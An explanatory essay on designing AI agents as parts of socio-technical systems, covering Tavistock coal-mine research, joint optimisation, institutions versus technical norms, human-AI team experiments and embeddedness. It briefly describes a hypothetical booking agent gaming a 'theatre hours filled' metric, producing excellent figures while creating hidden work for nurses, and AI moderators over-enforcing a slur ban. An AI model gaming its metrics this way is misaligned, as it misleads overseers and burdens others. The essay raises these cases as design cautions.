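# Designing AI agents as parts of socio-technical systems

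## What a socio-technical system is

A socio-technical system is one that needs people and social rules, as well as technology, to work. Civil aviation, the usual example, needs pilots, air-traffic controllers, licensing rules and insurance as well as aircraft and runways. Power grids, banks and hospitals are also socio-technical systems. Researchers now apply the idea to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and act on their surroundings with some independence. An agent that orders supplies or handles insurance claims is used among people who already have duties, habits and disagreements, and the quality of the result depends partly on them. Designing the agent as part of a socio-technical system means also designing some of its surroundings, such as the rules for who may overrule it and who answers for its mistakes.

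The term comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, whose researchers began studying British coal mines in 1949. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that he and his colleagues came to treat a workplace as two systems, the people and the equipment. By his account, they explained both a workplace's economic results and its workers' satisfaction by how well the two systems fit together.

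### Three building blocks

Engineers came to the idea through their own problem of deciding where a system ends. They can treat pilots and aviation law, for example, as parts of the system they are designing or as parts of its environment. *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* (Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, 2004) proposes including anything that the system needs to perform its intended function and that somebody can design.

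Kroes and colleagues applied the rule at three scales. A tyre on the landing gear works without an operator. An aeroplane needs a pilot, so the pilot belongs to the system, although engineers can train pilots but not build them. Civil aviation also needs licences, laws, banks and insurers. Kroes and colleagues reserve "socio-technical" for systems like civil aviation, which cannot function without social rules. They count these rules as part of the system, not just its context, because the hardware alone is hardly a system. It is unclear, they argue, what technical relation would connect a luggage belt to a runway and a booking computer.

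On this account, a socio-technical system has three building blocks: technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. Technical artefacts are physical objects that people design and use for some function. The definition includes people because an object's physical properties don't determine its proper use. If a screwdriver breaks while someone is chiselling wood with it, examining the steel can't settle whether chiselling was a proper use. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) defines institutions as social rules that enable and limit what people do to one another, not as organisations. A hospital is not an institution in this sense, but the rule that a surgeon must obtain consent is one, as is an unwritten custom about who speaks first in a meeting.

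People have different roles in a socio-technical system, and their role affects whether it makes sense to automate what they do. A pilot performs a task within the system, which an autopilot can take over. A passenger uses the system, and Kroes and colleagues point out that replacing passengers with "auto-passengers" would be absurd. People inside the system also redesign it as they work, by changing procedures or finding new uses for equipment, so no designer outside it has full control.

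The account acknowledges that its weak point is the phrase "intended function". A tyre has an intended function, but an airport's is much less clear, because airlines, neighbours, shops and governments would each describe it differently and none of them can impose their view on the rest. The boundary rule works best where people already agree about the system's purpose.

### What AI adds

In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who co-wrote that account, proposed adding artificial agents and technical norms to the building blocks of systems that contain AI. As Kudina and van de Poel restate his reasoning, AI differs from older technology in being autonomous, interactive and adaptive. It acts without an operator directing each step, exchanges information with its surroundings, and changes its behaviour in response. Older socio-technical systems also learned and adapted, but only through the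 people in them, whereas an AI system has technical parts that learn too.

An artificial agent is therefore hard to classify. It can fill a position that a person used to fill, but it was designed, like the tyre, and van de Poel holds that it has no intentions or moral agency. Older theory left little room for such agents. Ropohl (1999), in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, held that machines could take over many functions in a socio-technical system, "except for the goal-setting function of course". An agent that breaks a large task into smaller ones routinely sets subordinate goals, so Ropohl's exception is now narrower.

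When software agents interact, something has to regulate their interactions. Van de Poel assigns this role to technical norms, which are rules built into the software. (Kudina and van de Poel call them technical rules.) These norms do for artificial agents roughly what institutions do for people.

An invented example makes the five blocks easier to see. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to book its operating theatres. The agent deals with surgeons, with ward staff, with a rostering system that records who is on shift, and with software agents that belong to the hospital's suppliers. The system then contains:

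- Technical artefacts: the theatres and their equipment, the booking database, and the rostering system, which stores shifts and pursues no goal of its own.
- Human agents: surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses on the wards, the theatre manager, and the patients, who use the system without operating it.
- Institutions: the written rule that emergencies come before planned operations, the limits on working hours, the supply contracts, and an unwritten custom that the senior surgeon has Monday mornings.
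- Artificial agents: the booking agent and the suppliers' agents.
- Technical norms: a check in the database that rejects two bookings for one theatre at the same hour, and a protocol under which a supplier's offer lapses unless the booking agent confirms it within an hour.

The hospital is the booking agent's principal, the party it acts for. Each supplier's agent has a different principal. The booking agent fills the role of theatre scheduler, a position that carries the same duties, permissions and powers whoever holds it. A norm is a rule about what the holder of a role ought to do, may do or must not do, such as "the scheduler must not cancel an operation without telling the ward".

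### Whether an AI agent can follow an institution

Van de Poel sharply distinguished institutions from technical norms. He argued that artificial agents cannot directly perceive or follow institutions, because institutions are social constructs. Someone first has to translate an institutional rule into code, which works through physical causes rather than anyone's intentions. In the hospital, a programmer would have to turn "emergencies come before planned operations" into a priority field in the database.

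With language models, the hospital can now give the booking agent the theatre handbook itself. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reproduces this arrangement in 65 tasks. Each task places an agent in a different simulated company, with spreadsheets, mock email, a calendar and a procedure manual of 20 to 124 pages written by a domain expert. The agent has to follow the manual even where the immediate request invites something the manual forbids. The benchmark covers thirty model configurations from eleven providers. Its premise is that companies already give agents the kind of rules they give employees, but hardly anyone has tested whether this trust is warranted. Agents therefore have access to institutions in written form, but whether they obey them varies with the agent and the rule.

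A defender of van de Poel's view could reply that a handbook in a model's input is still only input, because the text alters a computation and the computation produces an action, all through physical causes. That may well be right, but it is equally true of a rule in the database, and the designer still has to tell the two kinds of rule apart. The agent can misread or break the handbook rule, but it cannot break the database rule because the software will not carry out the booking. Research on multi-agent computing has had names for this difference for some time. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) uses "regulation" for cases where designers state a norm and leave agents to comply, and "regimentation" for cases where they build the constraint into the machinery.

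The same rule can exist in both ordinary language and code. *MANTRA* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that takes a manual in ordinary language and a description of an agent's software tools, and generates machine-checkable tests. Its suite has 285 of these benchmarks in six domains. The code version of a rule is used to grade the sequence of actions an agent has already taken, whereas van de Poel needed the translation into code to get the rule to the agent.

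A stronger reason to doubt that language-model agents really follow institutions is that institutions rest on shared expectations, and handbooks record only some of them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs so rigidly that they expel minority users who have reclaimed one. The moderators follow the wording of the ban but miss what the community wanted from it. The booking agent could make the same sort of mistake with the senior surgeon's Monday mornings, which aren't written down anywhere.

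*Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) observes that most current systems give agents no explicit norms or institutions and rely on the underlying model to have absorbed them in training. Models may have done so, since they have learned from a great deal of human writing about conduct, but this is hard to verify. *Governance by Design* (2026) suggests checking whether an agent resists pressure to abandon a norm, behaves consistently across contexts, and responds differently to an appeal to a norm than to other social pressure. If agents uniformly failed all three tests, the paper's claim that they have something equivalent to internalised norms would no longer hold.

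Technical norms can also be hard to distinguish from institutional rules. Van de Poel allowed that technical norms might emerge among agents without a programmer writing them. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), such norms can grow out of agents' mutual expectations and feedback, and can come to resemble institutional regulation over time.

The remaining distinction is between two ways a rule can take effect, and no longer between rules for people and rules for machines. An institution is a shared social rule, which can apply to a nurse or a language model, and a technical norm is a rule built into the software to govern how artificial agents interact. A designer needs both. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes this point by separating an agent's technical access to databases and authorisation systems from its understanding of its role, the norms that apply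 to it and its place in the chain of authority. The booking agent needs permission to move operations to be useful, and it needs to understand the emergency rule to use that permission safely.

People create institutions, argue over them and maintain them, but it is not clear that AI agents do so yet. An agent that reads a hospital's handbook is subject to the hospital's rules, but this does not yet give it a role in making or maintaining them.

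### Four uses of the word

The definition so far comes from the philosophy of technology and systems engineering. Other fields use the term somewhat differently, and Kroes and colleagues warn readers not to confuse their notion with the Tavistock theory of work organisation.

The oldest use of "socio-technical" is in work design, where it describes planning jobs and machines together. Ropohl describes the aim as shaping both so that efficiency and humanity no longer conflict. Baxter's *Socio-technical Systems* gives the example of ETHICS, a method Enid Mumford developed in Britain in the early 1980s. Designers using it set goals for efficiency and job satisfaction side by side, and work out the technical and organisational options at the same time. A work designer in the hospital would ask how the booking agent affects the jobs of the theatre manager and the nurses.

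Systems engineers ask what they have to include to make the whole system function. In *Socio-technical Systems*, an entry in the field's online body of knowledge, Palmer offers the working definition "systems operating at the intersection of social and technical systems" but admits that the term is not well defined in the field. Palmer also reports an argument that all systems are socio-technical. If that were true, the term would exclude nothing, but it should exclude purely technical things such as an aeroplane tyre.

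Researchers in science and technology studies, a branch of social research, argue that technical merits alone cannot explain why a technology succeeds or fails. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, cite Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle, in which ideas about what women should be free to do had a surprisingly large influence on which early designs lasted. Some scholars in this tradition treat people and objects as similar nodes in one network. Kroes and colleagues object that this hides what a designer most needs to know, namely that the parts differ in kind and call for different methods.

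In multi-agent computing, a socio-technical system is a small society with explicit rules. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, calls it a "microsociety" of autonomous parties who interact with and about technical objects. For Chopra and Singh, the social members are people and organisations, called principals. Software agents may represent them, and the norms among them take a form that computers can process. Noriega, Padget and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Framework for Socio-Cognitive Technical Systems*, let humans and software participate on equal terms. They assume that the system has no access to how participants reach decisions and that some participants may be incompetent or ill-intentioned. They also distinguish the ideal rules, the software that implements those rules, and events in the world. In online chess, for example, a move counts only if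 the player sends it through the system and the rules of chess allow it.

Kudina and van de Poel find two ideas at the core of the socio-technical perspective. Technologies are parts of larger systems, and some essential parts of those systems are human or social. The fields that use this perspective disagree about which social parts matter and how they relate to the technical ones.

People writing about AI use "socio-technical" even more loosely. Chen and Metcalf found policy documents that never define it, and they complain that it is sometimes used as a label for whatever is messy or too hard to do. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, use it for a survey that covers ethics, economics, the environment and governance. That is a legitimate subject, but the word then means little more than "with society included". The five building blocks are more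 useful to a designer, who can check a design against them to see what is missing.

### Neighbouring ideas

"A human in the loop" means that a person approves or corrects what a machine does. An aeroplane with its pilot meets that description, but on Kroes and colleagues' account it is not a socio-technical system, because institutions play no part in it. Kudina and van de Poel discuss a government agency that uses an algorithm to find possible welfare fraud. Even if an official reviews every case the algorithm flags, the fairness of the outcome still depends on whether the official may depart from its advice, whether the agency gives priority to catching fraud or to avoiding false accusations, and whether the citizen can appeal to someone independent.

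A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact in a shared environment, and it may contain no people. The booking agent and a supplier's agent form one when they arrange a delivery. They also belong to a socio-technical system, because the delivery depends on a contract, a ward that needs the goods, and people who will have to correct the problem if the wrong goods arrive. Kroes and colleagues classified systems by whether they have agents and whether they have institutions, and put a question mark in the category for systems with institutions but no agents. If only humans count as agents, software agents that trade under human law with nobody operating them come close to fitting that category. But people still write and enforce the law, so such a system may lack humans only because of where someone chose to draw its boundary.

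Human-centred design starts from the needs and abilities of the person who will use a product. Baxter lists it among the approaches compatible with socio-technical thinking, and the two overlap a good deal. But Kudina and van de Poel note that work on human-computer interaction does not always pay attention to institutions, and a focus on users can also miss people who are affected by a product but don't use it. For example, the hospital might give its surgeons a booking screen that lets any of them move an operation with one gesture. The surgeons would like it, but the ward nurses, who never see the screen, would start to receive patients in the middle of a shift change. There would also be no rule about who was entitled to move an operation.

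## Joint optimisation: designing the work and the machine together

Joint optimisation means designing the social and the technical side of work together, so that the designer doesn't perfect one at the other's expense. The idea came from British coal mines. Trist recalled that when the Tavistock researchers arrived, productivity in the newly nationalised industry was not keeping up with mechanisation. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among the rest averaged 20%.

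One of the institute's trainees, Ken Bamforth, had been a miner. On a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, he found men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, working in small groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. Such groups had been common before mechanisation. They had disappeared with the spread of longwall mining, in which many men worked a long coal face with machines, each doing a single task under a supervisor. The Haighmoor miners said they had revived the older practice and adapted it to modern equipment. Their area manager had designed the technical scheme, and the men had proposed who would do what.

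The regional coal board soon stopped the research. By Trist's account, it feared losing control to the groups and insisted that they could never work on a longwall. The researchers later found such groups working on longwalls in the Durham coalfield.

### Two coal faces

The longwalls they studied ran on a daily cycle of three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electric machines, and others drilled it and blasted it loose. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the coal onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof as they went. Pullers then moved the conveyor forward for the next cut, while stonemen extended the tunnels. A shift that left its task unfinished caused problems for the next one.

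*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, reports a study first published in a 1963 book. The study compared two coal faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one task and its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as a single team, moved between tasks and shifts under a system they had devised themselves, and shared one pay packet equally.

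| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on ancillary work | 32% | 0.5% at most |
| Shifts lost to absence, all causes | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Absence after accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Cycles running late after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

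Ancillary work here means unproductive work caused by stoppages and disorganisation, including waiting time. On the conventional face, unavoidable ancillary work accounted for only 7 of the 32 percentage points. The other 25 came from work that one group had created for another.

The researchers called this "made work" and traced it to how management measured and paid each group. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they had little reason to care if they left coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and did not worry much about how their roof supports would affect the pullers. They also left an average of 11% of the coal on the face, which the pullers had to clear before starting their own job. Pullers spent 62% of their time on ancillary work. They found it an imposition but accepted it because management paid them extra.

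Each group interfered with the others' targets by pursuing its own, so the whole face could run badly without anyone being lazy or breaking a rule. Trist and colleagues described made work as an institution, and it was one in the sense used here, an unwritten rule that everybody on the face accepted. Managers had accepted it too. They had offered the face to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation, and at first did not believe that its organisation was causing the trouble.

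On the composite face, the shared pay had a fixed part that already covered ancillary work, while 42% of possible earnings depended on output. Making extra work for the next shift therefore cost everyone money. The men could also limit delays, because a shift that finished early carried on with the next task. Conventional groups could not do this because the next task belonged to another group. The composite face ran for 65 weeks without losing a cut, compared with 12 for the conventional face, which usually needed extra men to complete its cycles.

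Supervision changed as well. The conventional face had a price list of 170 items for settling pay, and its first-line supervisors spent much of their time bargaining over it or dealing with emergencies. The composite face's list had only seven items. Its supervisors had more time for safety and for planning supplies, although several felt at first that their jobs had vanished. The colliery manager said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

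### How much the comparison can support

The two faces' tonnages are not directly comparable, because the composite face had thicker coal (26 inches against 21) but also more stone mixed in with it. Trist and colleagues estimated that at full efficiency the composite face could have produced 5.6 tons per man and the conventional one 4.5. When each face's output is measured against its own potential, the composite face's advantage falls from about 50% to about 22%.

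The smaller figure fully allows for the conventional face's poorer haulage. Without that allowance, the face reached only 67% of its potential. The researchers suspected that the made work caused some of the haulage trouble, since managers kept taking maintenance men away to help faces that were running late. The true advantage could therefore be larger than 22%, but any figure depends on the researchers' estimates of potential.

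The researchers compared only one pair of coal faces, and had chosen the most extreme example of each type they had come across. They acknowledged that the best conventional faces would probably outproduce the worst composite ones, and claimed to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size. Trist was less cautious in 1981 when, apparently summarising the same comparison, he wrote that the composite face produced 25% more than one "similar in every respect" except work organisation.

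The composite team had a different pay scheme as well as a different way of working. Pay is the hardest difference to set aside because the explanation of made work depends heavily on it. Trist himself reports that several British coalfields had composite agreements in the mid-1950s and that the industry regarded them simply as wage settlements. The composite team was also self-selected, so its members may have got on unusually well from the start.

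A second comparison removes some of these problems. Trist and colleagues compared the composite face with a neighbouring face in the same pit, where another self-selected team of 41 worked under the same pay agreement with the same equipment. That team also shared its pay and assigned its own jobs, but its members mostly kept to one task and one place, while members of the original team rotated.

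The rotating team consistently extracted two to three percentage points more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week. When conditions worsened in the last five months and fillers had to move 17.5 tons each per shift, single-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but did not change significantly in the rotating team. Trist and colleagues attributed this to how the teams dealt with delays. Men with fixed jobs felt obliged to clear any backlog within their own shift, whereas men who had worked all three shifts were content to spread it over two or three.

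Both teams had the same pay scheme, so pay cannot explain these results. But the gain in output was small, and the comparison tested only job rotation. Both teams already had shared pay and control over their own work, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two arrangements, which were the main differences between the original pair of faces.

### From the mines to a design principle

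During an industrial democracy programme in Norway in the 1960s, Fred Emery, another Tavistock researcher, recast the search for a good fit between people and equipment as joint optimisation. As Trist restates the argument, a designer has to treat people and equipment differently because people have purposes, while equipment obeys the laws of nature. But neither can do the work without the other, and perfecting only one leaves the whole system working less well than it could.

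This conclusion holds only if the two sides interact. Suppose a result *F* depends on the technology *t* and the work arrangement *s*. If *F*(*t*, *s*) = *a*(*t*) + *b*(*s*), a company can choose the technology and the arrangement separately and still get the best result. Joint design improves the result when the best choice of technology depends on how people will work with it.

The hospital with the booking agent could face such a choice between an agent that fills every free hour in the operating theatres and one that leaves gaps. If ward shifts are fixed, the agent that leaves gaps may do better, because fewer patients arrive when nobody is ready for them. If the wards can adjust their own staffing, the agent that fills every hour may do better. If the hospital tests both agents only with fixed shifts, it will choose the one that leaves gaps and miss the better combination of agent and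 staffing.

"Optimisation" also needs a measure of success, and the tradition used two, economic performance and job satisfaction. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, describes a movement that wanted to make work humane and democratic, and to give human needs the same weight as technical ones "whenever possible". Performance and satisfaction can conflict, since an arrangement that produces more coal may make the job worse, and the principle of joint optimisation includes no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

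Responsible autonomy, one of several more specific principles from the same research, means that a group regulates its own work and is jointly accountable for the result. The composite miners decided who did each job, but management still decided which jobs needed doing, and the miners' pay depended on finishing the cycle.

Fred Emery also distinguished two ways of making work resilient. With redundancy of parts, each part does one thing and the organisation keeps spares. With redundancy of functions, each member can do more than the job normally requires. The conventional face relied on spares and needed reinforcements averaging 6% a week. The composite face needed none, because its members could move wherever the trouble was. Multiskilled people cost more to train, but the skills are already there when something unexpected happens.

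Minimal critical specification is the principle that designers must specify what is essential but should specify no more than that. Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, included it in a list of nine design principles in 1976. In practice it usually means giving a group clear objectives and letting its members choose the method. Another of Cherns's principles is that the people who experience a problem should correct it, as close as possible to where it started. They need to know about the problem to do that, so Cherns also wanted information to go first to the people who would act on it. Mumford points out that bureaucratic companies tend to collect figures on a group's efficiency and give them to its managers instead.

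### Critics, and a decline in use

In a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Job redesign*, Kelly (1979) challenged the theory's account of why redesigned work performs better. Kelly argued that for most employees the gains came from pay, control, better methods and the elimination of labour rather than more satisfying jobs. Kelly also denied that redesign served workers and employers equally, because some workers ended up working harder and others lost their jobs. Kelly tested this explanation against published cases and new material and judged that it explained them better than the older theories did, but acknowledged methodological and conceptual shortcomings.

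Kelly's argument fits the pay arrangements in the mines well, but pay alone is probably not enough. A filler on the conventional face who was given a share in total output would still have had no right to start on the pullers' work, and might not have known how. The shared pay gave composite miners a reason to keep the cycle moving, and their skills and authority let them do so.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989), a meta-analysis of 17 studies, is consistent with a role for both. It found larger productivity gains where the intervention raised financial incentives, as Kelly would expect, and where work groups were fully autonomous rather than only partly so or not at all. But interventions that changed the technology as well as the work improved productivity less than those that left the technology alone. New equipment may disrupt work for a while, or companies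 may buy it when they are already in difficulty. Either way, the result does not support the expectation behind joint optimisation that changing the work and the technology together brings the largest gain.

The benefits were also hard to keep. *Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's* (Goodman, 1980) describes an experiment at the Rushton coal mine in Pennsylvania. From 1973, crews took over responsibility for daily production from their foremen and learned one another's jobs, and every member was paid the crew's top rate. Over three years, productivity rose slightly, and safety practices, skills and attitudes improved. Pay and work organisation again changed together, so the experiment cannot settle the argument about the Durham mines.

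Trist, who was involved in the project, recalled that it failed when the mine tried to extend it. A few inexperienced recruits won places in a second autonomous section, which entitled them to the top rate of pay, and resentment over this split the union. Goodman found that productivity rose in about half of such projects across the United States. Of the projects he looked at that had begun at least five years earlier, at least 75% were no longer operating, including every one in a unionised workplace. The reasons included sponsors leaving, new workers receiving no training in the system, and rewards losing their appeal.

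Mumford's history puts more weight on the economy. In the 1970s industry was expanding and companies feared losing workers, so they had reason to make jobs more attractive. Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 work-improvement projects by 1973, and Norway passed a law entitling workers to demand jobs with variety, opportunities to learn and some power to decide. Recession then ended the labour shortage, and companies set out to cut costs. Many adopted lean production, which kept some teamwork but standardised the work. Few trade unions had supported the socio-technical approach, and many saw it as a threat to their influence.

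If Mumford is right, companies offered attractive jobs because workers were hard to find, and would have lost interest once they were easy to find, whether or not the approach worked. Its popularity in the 1970s and its later decline are therefore both weak evidence of whether it did.

Self-managing groups in British mining outlasted the research on them. Allsop and Wray report in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that these groups survived changes in pay systems and several new technologies. The groups ended with full automation, which included surveillance systems that let managers see how the work was done, whereas Cherns had wanted such information to reach the workers first.

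### When an AI agent joins the team

Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, extend joint optimisation to AI. They observe that earlier designers arranged the social side around fixed technology and processes, whereas an AI system may act with some autonomy and collaborate with people. They propose optimising at several levels at once, from the individual and the organisation to the wider ecosystem and society. They based the framework on a literature review and did not test it experimentally. Optimising at more levels makes measurement harder, since each level adds people whose aims may conflict.

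An AI agent can hold a role as a person does, but it doesn't need an interesting job or a share of the pay. Some of the principles still apply directly. For example, an agent that can do several kinds of task gives a team redundancy of functions, though copies that run on the same model may all fail at the same task.

Responsible autonomy transfers less well to AI agents. A team can let an agent regulate its own work, but the miners' autonomy depended on sharing the consequences when the cycle fell behind, and an agent loses nothing if the ward staff have to stay late. Designers can grade the agent on the completed job instead of its own part. This is the nearest equivalent to the miners' shared pay, but someone else still has to answer for the result.

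Without such a measure, an agent can easily produce made work. If the hospital judges its booking agent by theatre hours filled, the agent may book operations for which the wards have no beds, and nurses will then spend their time finding beds. The agent's figures would look excellent, and only someone who followed patients through the whole hospital would see the problem.

Minimal critical specification becomes harder to apply when the group includes an AI agent, because what counts as essential depends on what the group already knows. Experienced miners could work out the method from a clear objective. An agent that doesn't know about the senior surgeon's regular Monday morning booking needs to be told about it, or needs a rule that it must ask before moving any regular booking.

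### Experiments with human and AI teams

A direct test of joint optimisation would need four groups of workers: one with the old work and no agent, one with the old work and an agent, one with redesigned work and no agent, and one with both changes. Comparing each single-change group with the first group would measure the effect of that change alone. If the gain from making both changes exceeded the sum of those two effects, the agent and the redesign would be reinforcing each other. The field and laboratory experiments of 2025 and 2026 described here have other designs, so they provide less direct evidence about the principle.

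The largest took place in customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. It covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised an AI agent that dealt with standardised problems, and still handled the remaining chats themselves. They could take over from the agent whenever they chose, and software also passed them chats that seemed likely to fail.

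The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kind of chat that the agent was allowed to handle. Human workers could usually rescue a chat when the agent could not solve a technical problem. They were less successful when the software called them in because the customer was already frustrated. In those cases they sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions.

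As with the miners' inherited work, one party has to deal with another's failure. Pay may partly explain why workers made less effort with angry customers than with technical failures. For chats within the agent's range, they were paid by volume whether they or the agent did the talking, so they earned little from a long attempt to win back an angry customer. But the same terms applied to technical failures, so pay cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues emphasise timing instead, because by the time the software reacted to a customer's anger, there was often little chance of winning the customer back.

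When workers chose to step in earlier, they kept up their effort better and ratings suffered less. Letting them intervene sooner would fit Cherns's advice to correct problems near their source, but the evidence that it helps is weaker than the experiment's size suggests. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the agent, but the workers chose when to intervene and may have stepped in early on chats that were easier to rescue.

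Workers who supervised the agent also paid more attention to their other chats, which the agent never touched, and switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality did not change materially. An evaluation would need to measure the agent's chats and the workers' other chats separately to detect both the fall in ratings and the benefit to the others.

Wang and colleagues consider giving supervision to specialists, which might improve the agent's chats but could wear the supervisors down and erode their skills. They conclude that neither arrangement is better in every respect, but their experiment did not compare the two. It also had no group that received the agent without the new process for supervision and handover, so it cannot show how much the redesign contributed. The agent was a 2024 system that could take fewer than 10% of chats. Agents in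 late 2026 are far more capable, so a company using one would probably see effects of a different size.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which a chatbot handled the routine first stage and screened out people who weren't interested. Agents who had its help became more efficient on average, but the less skilled ones took longer to complete their work because the customers left for them were the difficult ones. These less skilled agents reported stress and lower morale, while their more skilled colleagues reported greater motivation and freedom.

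In the other study, a chatbot advised customer-support workers while they handled the conversations themselves. Productivity rose by 15% overall and by up to 30% among less experienced workers. Similar technology therefore helped weaker workers most in one arrangement and strained them in the other. The two workplaces differed in many other ways, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the idea that an agent's effect depends on which part of the work it does.

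Many experiments vary the agent but leave the work alone. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,258 people each spent 40 minutes making advertisements with an AI partner. The experimenters varied how the agent's personality matched the person's, but in every pair only the human could submit an advertisement. They judged the results by having other people rate them and by testing some on the social network X. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes three-person groups in which one or two members were secretly AI agents. The agents had supportive or contrarian personas, but every group had the same kind of ten-minute discussion. Such experiments can help a designer choose an agent for a given job, but they can't show whether the job should change.

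*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) comes closer to the way the Tavistock researchers worked. Its researchers placed a system called Team Agent in real work teams, with the same access as a human colleague if the team wanted that, and kept changing the agent in response to what happened. Teams could limit whom it could message privately and add a "#NoAgent" tag to any message or document they did not want it to read. Like the miners, the teams decided part of the arrangement themselves. But because the agent and the rules developed together in ordinary use, it would be hard to measure what each contributed.

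Even a well-measured gain over unaided workers may not justify a mixed team. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) analyses studies in which clinicians read medical cases with and without AI. Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone, but not better than the AI alone. The paper therefore proposes rerunning some of a team's tasks with only the human and others with only the agent, and putting more effort into whichever comparison is harder to settle. Its clinical data come from reader studies, not from hospitals using the systems.

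A hospital with such results could divide the work differently, perhaps by sending the clinician only the cases where a second judgement helps. It could also take the clinician off the task. Joint optimisation does not rule this out if accuracy is the only measure, and Kelly had already listed eliminating labour as one of the ways redesign raises performance. Mumford's version, which gives human needs equal weight, would require the hospital to consider what work the clinician was left with.

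## Embeddedness: how an agent's surroundings shape what it does

An agent's effect on a team depends partly on the work around it, and researchers often express this by calling the agent "embedded" in its surroundings. Matt Ratto, who studies information at the University of Toronto, complained in 2025 that developers build many agents "in a decontextualized way", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Social agentics*. Ratto wanted designers to acknowledge AI's embeddedness. The word can stand for three claims of increasing strength:

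- The causal claim is that the effects of an agent's action depend on the setting.
- The constitutive claim is that roles and rules in the setting decide what the action counts as, for example a payment, an order or a promise.
- The formative claim is that the agent and the setting change each other over time.

An agent is fully embedded in a social structure when all three conditions hold. To be deployed, it only has to be running for users. An agent that converts files between formats may be used worldwide and still be hardly embedded, because it holds no role and nobody reorganises their work around it.

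The sociologist Mark Granovetter used "embeddedness" differently in 1985, arguing that economic behaviour depends on networks of personal relations. A buyer may trust a supplier, for instance, because they have dealt with each other for years. The hospital's booking agent has no such relations, but it is embedded in the sense used here, because whether its message to a supplier counts as an order depends on a contract.

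### Testing the three claims

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment that cleanly tests the causal claim. People repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each participant's partner was either a human or a bot, and the researchers told participants which it was, sometimes falsely. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disclosed that they were bots.

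An agent whose effects stayed the same when researchers changed its setting would be evidence against the causal claim. Few people would expect that of an agent that deals with the public, so the claim is easy to accept but not very informative. As with joint optimisation, a designer mainly needs to know whether the setting changes which agent is best.

The constitutive claim is that an agent's surroundings help determine what its action is, not only what follows from it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that dismissing someone because of their race or gender is illegal, while dismissing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. Similarly, the booking agent's message "Theatre 2, Tuesday, 9 a.m." is a booking if the hospital has given the agent the scheduler's role, and otherwise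 only a suggestion.

This claim differs from the causal one because "booking" means more than that people will act on the message. People can be wrong about what an action counts as. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry into fraud policy, quotes a benefit claimant whom officials had labelled a fraudster until an appeals tribunal ruled otherwise. If fraud were whatever officials treated as fraud, the tribunal would have had nothing to correct.

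The constitutive claim fails for actions that we can fully describe without mentioning any rule. A robot that knocks over a glass of water has spilled the water whatever the rules are. But much of the office work that companies give to agents, such as paying, ordering and approving, depends on rules.

The formative claim is the hardest to establish because it requires a technology and its surroundings to change each other. Selbst and colleagues cite Stephen Barley's research on the arrival of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals. Radiologists and technicians were already struggling for power, and they began to fight over who could run the scanners and interpret the results. The scanners affected the hospitals, but the example doesn't show that the hospitals changed the scanners.

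Researchers can test the claim by removing the agent. If people immediately go back to their old behaviour, the agent influenced them only while it was present. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles with automated help in braking or steering. The researchers kept observing the drivers after switching the help off, and found effects on how the drivers gave way to each other that they would have missed by measuring only immediate performance.

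The other half of the test is whether the agent has changed. An agent with a fixed model and no memory between tasks doesn't change through use, so the formative claim is false for that agent, however much its users adapt. The claim can become true once the agent keeps notes on its users or its developer retrains it on records of its work.

### The same algorithm in different agencies

These claims matter for fairness. In Kudina and van de Poel's welfare-fraud example, the outcome depends on officials' discretion, citizens' right to appeal and the political climate around fraud, as well as on the algorithm.

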